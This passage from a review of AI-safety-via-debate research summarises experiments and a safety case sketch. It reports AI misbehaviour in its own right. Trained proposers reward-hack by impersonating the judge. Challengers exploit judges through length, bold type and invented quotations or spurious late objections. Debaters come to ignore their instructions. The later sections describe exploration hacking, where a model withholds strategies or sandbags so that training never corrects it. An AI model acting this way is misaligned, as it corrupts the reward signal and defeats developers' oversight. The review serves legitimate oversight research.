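| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 99 | 100 | 51 | 78 | 78 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 96 | 99 | 30 | 53 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 95 | 95 | 39 | 67 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 93 | 95 | 58 | 58 | 47 |
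| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 84 | 88 | 62 | 57 | 63 |

For the first three pairs, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy. The judges rejected many more bad answers and accepted at least as many good ones, so they had not merely become more likely to disagree. With Gemini, 23% of the answers the judge accepted under consultancy were wrong, compared with 12% under debate. If developers used the verdicts as rewards, debate would roughly halve the share of rewards going to wrong answers. For the last two pairs, debate made no significant difference.

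The high acceptance rates overstate proposer competitiveness because they cover only the puzzles the proposer solved. In the general bound, α describes a proposer that names a good answer every time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could do so on only 62.5% of the puzzles. If we count the unsolved puzzles as losses, α is 0.375. With the measured β of 0.22 taken at face value and η = 0.02, the limit on wrong answers is 53%, even though the judge never rejected a right answer in debate.

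### What the challenger knows and the judge does not

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the challenger was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They compared the macro-F1 of the challenger's own opinion with that of a judge who saw only the solution. In the three pairs where debate helped, the challenger scored roughly 12 to 20 points higher. It scored less than one point higher in the smaller Qwen pair and lower in the gpt-oss pair. The gpt-oss challenger objected to 47% of wrong programs, while the judge rejected 60% of them when it saw only the programs.

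A more obvious predictor, whether the debating model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not distinguish the pairs in which debate helped. The model was better at checking in all five pairs, including the two in which debate did not help. The judge benefits only if the challenger notices things that the judge would have missed.

In the pairs that gained, the judge rejected bad answers about as often as the challenger objected to them. Most failures to refute a wrong solution therefore seem to have happened before the argument began, when the challenger read the solution and agreed with it. Unfounded objections were less common, at 1% to 3% of correct puzzle solutions and 4% to 16% of correct programs.

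The Opus pair shows that a challenger can also help good answers. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected 60% of the bad ones, compared with 53% after a debate. But it also rejected 35% of the good ones, because it could not solve the puzzles itself. In debate, the challenger's agreement led the judge to accept 99% of the good ones. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate therefore improved proposer competitiveness and slightly weakened challenger competitiveness.

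To see how much depended on the judge, Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that was already debating. Debate's macro-F1 stayed at about 0.84, but consultancy's rose from 0.69 to 0.81, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the advantage to 7 points. With both changes, the advantage was 2 points, which was not significant. The size of the benefit on this pair therefore reflects the judge's weakness without help as much as the challenger's skill.

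### Judges that check and judges that summarise

A judge also has to act on an objection. One programming problem asks for a tree with n points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program reported that the task was impossible only if the total was below n. The true minimum is 2n − 1, so with three points no total below 5 is possible. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted the program when it saw no objection. After the challenger pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a case with three points and a total of 3, saw that the program failed, and rejected it.

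The gpt-oss judge responded differently to a program that printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1. The challenger named this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and record how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking. In the three pairs that gained, judges checked 78% to 100% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a challenger and in only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person verified these labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be noise. Having an extra opinion seems to have led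 these two judges to check less often.

Five pairs are too few to tell which condition matters more, and the two judges that stopped checking were also the two whose challengers knew no more than the judges did. In every pair, the judge and the debaters came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots that a challenger from another developer would not have.

### Replies that changed nothing

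Almost all of the benefit came from the challenger's opening statement. In the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the whole debate or only the solution and the opening statement. Of the smaller Qwen pair's 988 verdicts, the later speeches moved 104 towards acceptance and 28 towards rejection, without improving macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping after one criticism cost about two cents per problem instead of six.

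This is in tension with the theory, which relies heavily on replies. Demski's argument, for instance, requires that a proposer be able to expose a false objection. But these challengers had no incentive to invent objections and rarely made unfounded ones, so proposers had little to correct. Replies also did not always work when they were needed. In one debate, the challenger traced a correct program by hand and forgot to update a variable. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the challenger repeated the faulty trace.

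Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that are not being trained. A challenger rewarded for every successful objection would have a reason to make false ones, and the proposer's reply might then become essential.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges were 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the lone consultant. The researchers relied on the judges' lack of expertise rather than hiding text from them. They also arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

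Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. After the exchanges, the debate group was about nine points ahead.

Even 57.6% accuracy is a weak basis for a guarantee. If the errors were evenly divided between rejecting true statements and accepting false ones, α and β would both be about 0.42, and with η = 0.02 the upper limit on wrong answers would be 81%. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%, but discussion among the judges after the debate brought no further improvement. Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate and were at least 85% confident, three quarters were right, though only 28% of judgments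 reached that level of confidence.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges answering the same questions. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so there were more questions on which a debate could confuse them than questions on which it could inform them.

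Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to begin with a true or a false belief about the topic. After a debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% among those with a true one. The debate gave each group better arguments for the belief it started with. A challenger is supposed to move judges away from a false belief, and here the opposite happened, though this may be more because the judges were following their instructions than because they resisted persuasion.

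### Gaps in ability

Most fixed-debater studies use the same model for both debaters, so the studies as a group provide little direct evidence about proposers that are much stronger than their challengers. They do vary the gap between the debaters and the judge.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models with a wide range of general ability debate and judge 20 questions from each of four sets. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games for every one it loses. On three of the four sets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading a judge. One would expect this when a single model argues both sides, since any improvement in the dishonest debater also improves its opponent.

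Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the debaters were 400 points above the judge in general ability. Their estimate for debate was 51.7%, far better than in the other three games they studied, which were all below 14%. But a judge who tossed a coin in a debate would be right 50% of the time, so at this gap the judge would learn almost nothing, even though the debaters were perfectly matched.

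Other studies found that making both debaters stronger improves the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this on hidden stories, Sudhir and colleagues reproduced it, and Kenton and colleagues saw a smaller effect across a range of tasks. These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if better debaters help only judges who can follow them. This would also fit the two pairs that did not gain in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

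The effect of improving only the proposer is less clear. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work on models that criticise their own output, which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. A developer who upgraded only the proposer would get answers that are harder to criticise, without a better critic to offset the harm.

### Verdicts that depend on presentation

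The way a debater argues can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with 68 written debates about detective stories. In each, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, in a style meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment, and left the evidence in the story unchanged. Each of 369 people then read one debate and named a culprit.

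The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four kinds of manipulation had estimated effects between 7 and 11 points, but none was significant on its own. The average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary attempt at manipulation, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

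An effect of this size could weaken a guarantee considerably. A challenger can use such a style against a good proposal and a proposer can use it for a bad one, so both α and β rise. If each rose by 0.086 from the values in the first worked example, 0.05 and 0.2, the limit on bad actions would rise from 11% to 25%.

People who recognised which side was manipulating them were less likely to side with it (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else). This suggests that a challenger might counter manipulation by pointing it out, but only 30% of participants identified the manipulative side, and the debaters had no instruction to warn them.

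Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others. The second pair may have been harder.

The debaters in this study used manipulative styles because the researchers told them to. To find out whether models would discover such styles on their own, researchers would have to train them with a reward for winning.

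## Experiments that train the debaters

Developers who used debate as intended would train models over many rounds, rewarding them for winning. This is a harder test than having fixed models argue, because training reinforces whatever wins. The defender may learn misleading defences faster than the challenger learns to refute them, so both competitiveness assumptions can hold at the start of training and fail later.

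### How training can undo a good start

Suppose 70% of a proposer's answers are right, 29% contain ordinary mistakes and 1% use a trick that always fools the judge. After hearing both debaters, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of those with ordinary mistakes. Each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
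|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 73% | 32% |
| 10 | 96% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 40 | 51% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 11% | 99% | almost 100% |

Accuracy rises and then falls sharply, while the judge's approval rises throughout. At the start, the challenger defeats 68% of wrong answers because few of them use the trick, but after ten rounds nearly all of them do.

If the challenger learned to expose the trick more than 10% of the time, right answers would win more often than any kind of wrong answer and would eventually take over. Apart from η, this is the condition α + β < 1 from the general bound. Here α is 0.1, so β must be below 0.9.

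*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises the reward but lowers correctness, a pattern known as reward hacking, and reports this pattern in a language model. Checking some of the answers and using the results to correct the training reversed the decline in correctness.

### Debaters with assigned answers

In an early success, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a lone consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

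Most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy closed when the judge saw two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned each debater an answer, so a debater with the wrong answer could not improve its chances by switching to the correct one. The experiment shows that training debaters can help a judge, but not that it leads a proposer to give better answers.

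### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the proposer choose its own answer. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the reward. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, the proposer, Alice, solved a mathematics problem and the challenger, Bob, criticised the solution. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles.

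The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the challenger's was the rest. The problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve about two thirds of them, slightly more than the proposer could before training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

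One experiment compared debate with training the proposer alone against the same judge, and with a ceiling in which the proposer was rewarded for matching the known answer. Without a challenger, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a challenger, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The ceiling was 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the proposer-only peak and the ceiling.

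The researchers consider the lack of a decline more important than the two-point gain, because developers without the answers would not know when to stop training. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but concede that this is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three runs without a challenger and four with one.

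The proposer trained alone learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the challenger. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer trained in debate did not learn to impersonate the other participants, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

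When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer's skill at persuading the judge transferred more easily to new problems than its skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This would give misleading defences an advantage in training.

### What happened to the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The MCC fell steadily without a challenger but remained stable for much longer in debate.

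MCC combines the judge's two kinds of error, so a stable MCC does not show that both assumptions still hold. If three quarters of answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.52, and so does one that accepts 80% and rejects 77%. If we take these rates as 1 − α and 1 − β, with η = 0.02, the general bound limits wrong answers to 23% in the first case and 31% in the second.

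The experiment also gives some evidence about η. The researchers matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The challenger seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the proposer about 40% of the way through, with no clear cycling. The debaters may therefore have been close to an equilibrium among the strategies that training could find, though better strategies that training never tried could still exist.

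### Challengers that exploit the judge

These results depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the challenger wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

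This is a failure of proposer competitiveness so severe that the general bound gives no guarantee. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do. The word limit protects good proposals, but it may prevent a challenger from explaining a subtle flaw.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the challenger's advantage to seeing the solution before writing its critique, whereas the proposer must prepare for any critique. They are willing to let the challenger lie, because developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training. But they were disappointed that the challenger used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "irrefutable" flaws.

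Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent study in which Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier competition problems. The proposer's accuracy rose in that study too, but the challenger learned to make spurious criticisms and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a longer version of the game, the challenger learned to praise the solution at first and denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

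Accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose right answers win 30% of debates and wrong answers win 10%. The judge rejects most right answers, but they still earn three times as much reward as wrong ones, so the proposer has reason to give them. The guarantee is weak, however, because with α = 0.7, β = 0.1 and η = 0.02, it allows up to 82% of answers to be wrong.

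Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and its judge could already assess the solutions. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and harder problems, and trained all of the model's weights.

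These differences may matter, but neither study varied them one at a time. The word limit could matter as much, since the DeepMind challenger also overwhelmed the judge when there was no limit. Carro and colleagues, who cite both studies, describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

### When a reply helps

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The challenger then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the proposer reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy nearly to the level the standard judge reached without a reply.

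A reply made no difference with the standard judge. The result with the weakened judge fits what Elasky and colleagues suggest, that replies might become essential once training rewards false objections.

The challenger had more trouble convincing the judge than recognizing wrong solutions. In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the proposer and trained the challenger using the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict. A challenger may therefore be unable to convince the judge even when it is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions.

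The reward also overrode the debaters' instructions. A proposer told to give wrong answers did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. A challenger told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that had learned a harmful aim in earlier training might be harder to correct.

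### Strengthening one debater at a time

When both debaters train together, it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in accuracy. In 2026, the research organisation Arcadia Alignment separated their effects by selecting among samples from fixed models, a method called best-of-N.

For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, the judge estimated how likely the solution was to be right. A stronger proposer draws n solutions and keeps the one with the best expected score after criticism. A stronger challenger draws m critiques and keeps the one that lowers the judge's estimate most.

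The strength of the selection is easy to calculate. Rank the N solutions from 1, the lowest score, to N, the highest. Drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best selects the solution with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution's chance rises from 2% to 18%, and the combined chance of the top five rises from 10% to 65%.

Raising n while holding the challenger fixed tests challenger competitiveness, because the proposer searches harder for solutions that survive criticism. If its win rate rises while its accuracy falls, it is finding wrong solutions that the challenger cannot refute. Raising m while holding the proposer fixed strengthens the challenger. If the stronger challenger lowers the scores of right solutions as much as those of wrong ones, it is finding misleading objections, which threatens proposer competitiveness. Strengthening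 the proposer's replies separately, in the same way, tests whether it can answer such objections.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters in the main experiments, and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges. They used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean). They chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. Building the full set of solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per question.

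Arcadia Alignment reports gains in accuracy of 20% to 40% from best-of-10 selection, but the gains depended on the task and the format. On the programming questions with no challenger, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a sign that it was exploiting the judge. Adding a challenger removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a challenger, and a challenger and a reply each raised it further. On the Lean proofs, a challenger raised accuracy but a reply lowered it.

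On the programming questions and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer a comparable amount of extra text to think in, but on the Lean proofs the extra thinking worked better.

Strengthening the challenger made almost no difference to average accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers consider this result inconclusive because selecting more strictly from a limited pool makes the estimates noisier. On five of ten programming questions, a stronger challenger helped by finding inputs on which the program failed. On another question, a stronger challenger did harm because even the strongest critiques included no such input.

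### A winning critique with the wrong number

One published success is less reassuring than it looks. The proposer's program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. A typical critique calculated an average of 6 for a tree with two branches, each one step long. This matched the formula, so the critique could only claim that the formula must fail somewhere else. The judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger critique gave the average for the same tree as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

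The correct average is 5 steps. The walk takes one step to reach the first end and one to return to the centre. Each move from the centre then has an even chance of reaching the unvisited end, and each trip back to the visited end adds two steps, so the walk needs three more steps on average. The program was wrong, and the case in the critique proves it, but the critique's calculation was also wrong.

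The judge had to answer in a single word, with no written reasoning. A judge that accepts faulty arithmetic against a bad program might also accept it against a good one. Letting the Qwen judge reason before answering the programming questions did not change the conclusions about strengthening the challenger.

A follow-up analysis posted in the comments found that averaging the judge's estimates over many critiques improved accuracy considerably. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions when the proposer could reply. So most of the benefit came from reducing noise in the judge's estimates rather than from a stronger opponent.

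### Fixed and trained challengers

This result appears to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, who found that using a fixed challenger worked no better than using none. They concluded that the challenger must train alongside the proposer.

A difference between the methods could explain this. Like quantilization, selecting the best of ten limits how much more likely any answer can become, here to a factor of ten, so a trick that a model uses once in a million attempts would still appear at most once in 100,000. Reinforcement learning can make the same trick routine, as it did with the solutions that impersonated the judge. A fixed challenger might therefore cope with a best-of-ten proposer but not with one trained by reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment notes that best-of-N cannot capture tricks that a model learns on one question and applies to others, and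 that a stronger challenger may start to help only once the proposer has begun to exploit a fixed one.

*RLAC* (2025) also reports that trained challengers work better than fixed ones. In one experiment, a proposer model wrote short biographies and a challenger picked a fact that was probably false. An external program then checked that fact against Wikipedia. The challenger won if the fact was false, and the proposer won otherwise.

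An 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies reached 88.9% factual precision with less than a fifth as many checks as a method that checked every fact, which reached 86.7%. But the program checked the specific fact the challenger named, so the challenger could not win by bluffing. The DeepMind researchers had to control that danger with word limits, and few tasks that call for debate have such a checker.

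### A trial of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails* (AAAI symposium series, 2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover (the proposer) broke the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator (the challenger) assigned them probabilities. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

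The prover earned rewards for exposing inaccurate probabilities and for breakdowns that led to correct answers. The estimator was trained to minimise the squared difference between its probabilities and the stronger model's verdicts. The original protocol instead sets the estimator's payoff to the negative of the prover's, so the proof would not cover this game even if training had gone well.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in the sample debate its probabilities were all near one half. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou link these failures to four assumptions in the theory.

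| Assumption | What they measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator is well calibrated | Error in its probabilities | No consistent improvement |
| Breakdowns are stable | Whether subclaims stayed relevant | Subclaims drifted off topic |
| Each player responds well to the other | The prover's reward and how far it moved from the original model | Low reward and almost no movement |
| Final judgments are reliable | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, weakly related to correctness |

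The second measure is only loosely related to stability, because an argument can stay on topic and still be very fragile.

The abstract says the models settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. The results support the second description better. An estimator that always answers one half is uninformative, but the prover barely changed from the original model, so there is little sign that it learned to exploit anything. In terms of the general bound, the trial mainly shows a large η and provides little evidence about α or β.

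Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they list model size and computing power among their limitations. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion also failed to improve, which is some evidence that size isn't the only cause, though these models are also small.

The amount of training is at least as plausible an explanation. The main runs lasted up to 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover got at most 20 updates. This schedule follows advice in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to update the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces a nearly best response. The extra updates cannot bring the estimator closer to a best response if it does not improve.

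Arnesen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did learn to debate questions from the same benchmark. They first trained it on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, and adjusted the judge to give calibrated probabilities. Their game was simpler, but their success suggests that small models can learn from debate when they start with some skill and a reliable reward. Guan and Hou propose similar preparation, including training the estimator on its own before pairing it with the prover. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, so their trial does not show whether the protocol handles them.

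### Critics of critics in mathematics

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained models to criticise mathematical proofs on a much larger scale. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that writes proofs and a verifier that lists their flaws and scores each proof 0, ½ or 1. The generator acts as the proposer, and the verifier acts as both challenger and judge, since its score is the generator's reward.

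At first the researchers rewarded the verifier only for matching scores given by mathematicians. A verifier could therefore be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof a zero even if it cited a flaw that did not exist. To prevent this, they trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a worthless explanation received no reward. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

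Checking criticisms matters for sound proofs as well as flawed ones. In its most demanding tests, the system stopped searching early only if a proof passed 64 separate checks. If each check independently had a 10% chance of finding a fatal flaw, at least one of the 64 would find it 99.9% of the time. But if each check also had a 1% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, 47% of sound proofs would fail. Repeated checking strengthens the challenger but can also defeat good proposals, and using another critic to check the criticisms is one way to prevent this.

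The generator also had to assess its own proof, and earned part of its reward for agreeing with the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues intended this to reward admitting an error more than hiding it. If the generator has detected a fatal flaw in its proof, admitting it earns more only when the verifier is more likely to catch the flaw than to give the proof full marks. The reward therefore discourages honesty about flaws that the verifier usually misses.

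The trained system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results do not depend on the verifier's grading. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a related method, rewarding a verifier for critiques that agree with expert assessments and accepting a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks.

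This is the strongest evidence here that trained criticism can keep improving a capable proposer, but it comes from proofs, which are easier to check than most actions. A proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is valid, and mathematicians usually agree about whether a step follows. The value of a business plan or a public policy depends on facts outside the argument and on consequences that may take years to appear, so experts would have far more trouble labelling which objections are real. DeepSeek's critics learned from such expert labels before automated labelling replaced human work in the last two rounds of training. They were also not playing a zero-sum game.

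## What a debate guarantee would support in a safety case

A limit on wrong answers is not enough to make a system safe, because safety also depends on what people do with the answers and how much damage a wrong one can cause. Engineers in dangerous industries combine these factors in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

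In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outlined a safety case for an AI system that learns through debate. They do not think current techniques can support the argument, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out which evidence is missing. They leave boxes in their diagram blank where they have no evidence.

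Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases in general for justifying a system only when it is about to be deployed, and for relying on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and testing is only one step. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because their main evidence is a theory of how training shapes the system. But they start from a pre-trained model, so they leave out everything that happened before debate training.

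### An AI researcher inside a company

The system in the sketch does AI research for the company that built it. One copy advises the developers but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for about 12 hours, does one to two weeks of human work and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They ask only technical questions that don't involve value judgments, such as how a computer-using agent should store its context. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman.

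They wrote the argument with prover-estimator debate in mind but expect it to work for other protocols. After training, the debaters continue to dispute every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results. A separately trained "checker" version of the model then debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

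### The four claims

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, at most a small fraction ε′ of the system's answers are wrong.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

"Global" means that neither debater could do much better with any other policy, including one that training never tried. Diminishing returns from further training suggest only a local equilibrium, in which small changes to the policy no longer help.

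The two competitiveness assumptions mainly support the second claim. They supply α and β, the first claim supplies η, and the formula for bad actions gives ε′ from all three. With the values from the first worked example, ε′ is about 11%. Lowering ε′ to 1% with β still at 0.2 would require α + 2η to be at most 0.008, so the proposer could lose almost none of the debates in which it defended a good action well.

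The first claim also depends on the debaters' resources, so the developer must show that efficient models could reach the equilibrium and that training can find them. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that the challenger needs only polynomially more computing power than the proposer. As weak evidence that training could find such models, they note that efficient algorithms can solve leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table, though a debate is too large to write out this way.

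The theorems about debate do not cover the third and fourth claims. Even if both competitiveness assumptions held perfectly, the safety case could still fail because the model behaves differently in use or because one mistake is enough to cause a disaster.

### Debaters that avoid winning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces. A model that understands this could deliberately avoid some strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. For example, a challenger might know a decisive objection to one kind of bad proposal but never raise it.

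Suppose the challenger gets 100,000 chances to criticise such proposals. If it raises the objection once in 1,000 attempts, the objection comes up about 100 times, wins, and becomes more common. If it raises the objection once in a billion attempts, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the objection ever comes up. The winning objection exists in both cases, so β is small. But in the second case training settles with the challenger still losing, and the reward curve may look as flat as at a true equilibrium.

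The missing objection raises η. If the proposer names a bad action in 60% of debates and the challenger could refute 80% of those but refutes none, the challenger could raise its win rate by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. So η is at least 0.48, and with α = 0.05 and β = 0.2 the formula gives 1.26, which sets no limit because the fraction of bad actions can't exceed 1 anyway. A developer who took the flat curve as evidence that η was 0.02 would wrongly conclude that at most 11% of actions were bad.

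Buhl and colleagues therefore want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward. They think this is a better-defined goal than showing that a model is not scheming, but they do not know how to achieve it. One idea is to train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Another is to keep training the challenger against a fixed proposer and see whether the proposer's reward falls. The second test can miss a challenger that keeps holding back during the extra training.

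In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) provided the first experimental evidence that models can resist reinforcement learning in this way. They fine-tuned models to underperform on chosen tasks, and some kept underperforming despite further training meant to bring out the hidden ability. Monitors could detect these models, and training on examples of good work quickly restored their performance. In debate, however, such training would require examples of the objections the challenger is hiding, and people may not know what those objections are.

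The researchers deliberately created this behaviour and did not test it in debates. They also found that current frontier models can reason about suppressing their own exploration when they have enough information about their training. These models lacked mainly the tendency to act on such reasoning.

One commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch argued that a complete solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment, because developers would need a way to make an AI reveal anything it knows that they could verify, even a password it would never produce by chance. The commenter also thought that ordinary exploration might fail because the tree of possible arguments is so large, and that developers would not know when to stop training because more of it would probably always make the debaters somewhat better.

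The password example is mainly a problem for worst-case guarantees, which were the commenter's target. Some secrets barely affect the bound on average errors, because an objection that would change the result of one debate in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to η. A secret that would change many results, such as a general method for exposing false research, is a more serious danger.

### The people at the end of the argument

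To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with M, the full procedure it is meant to shorten. M follows every path through the tree of arguments and consults a simulated human judge on each. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even after small disturbances.

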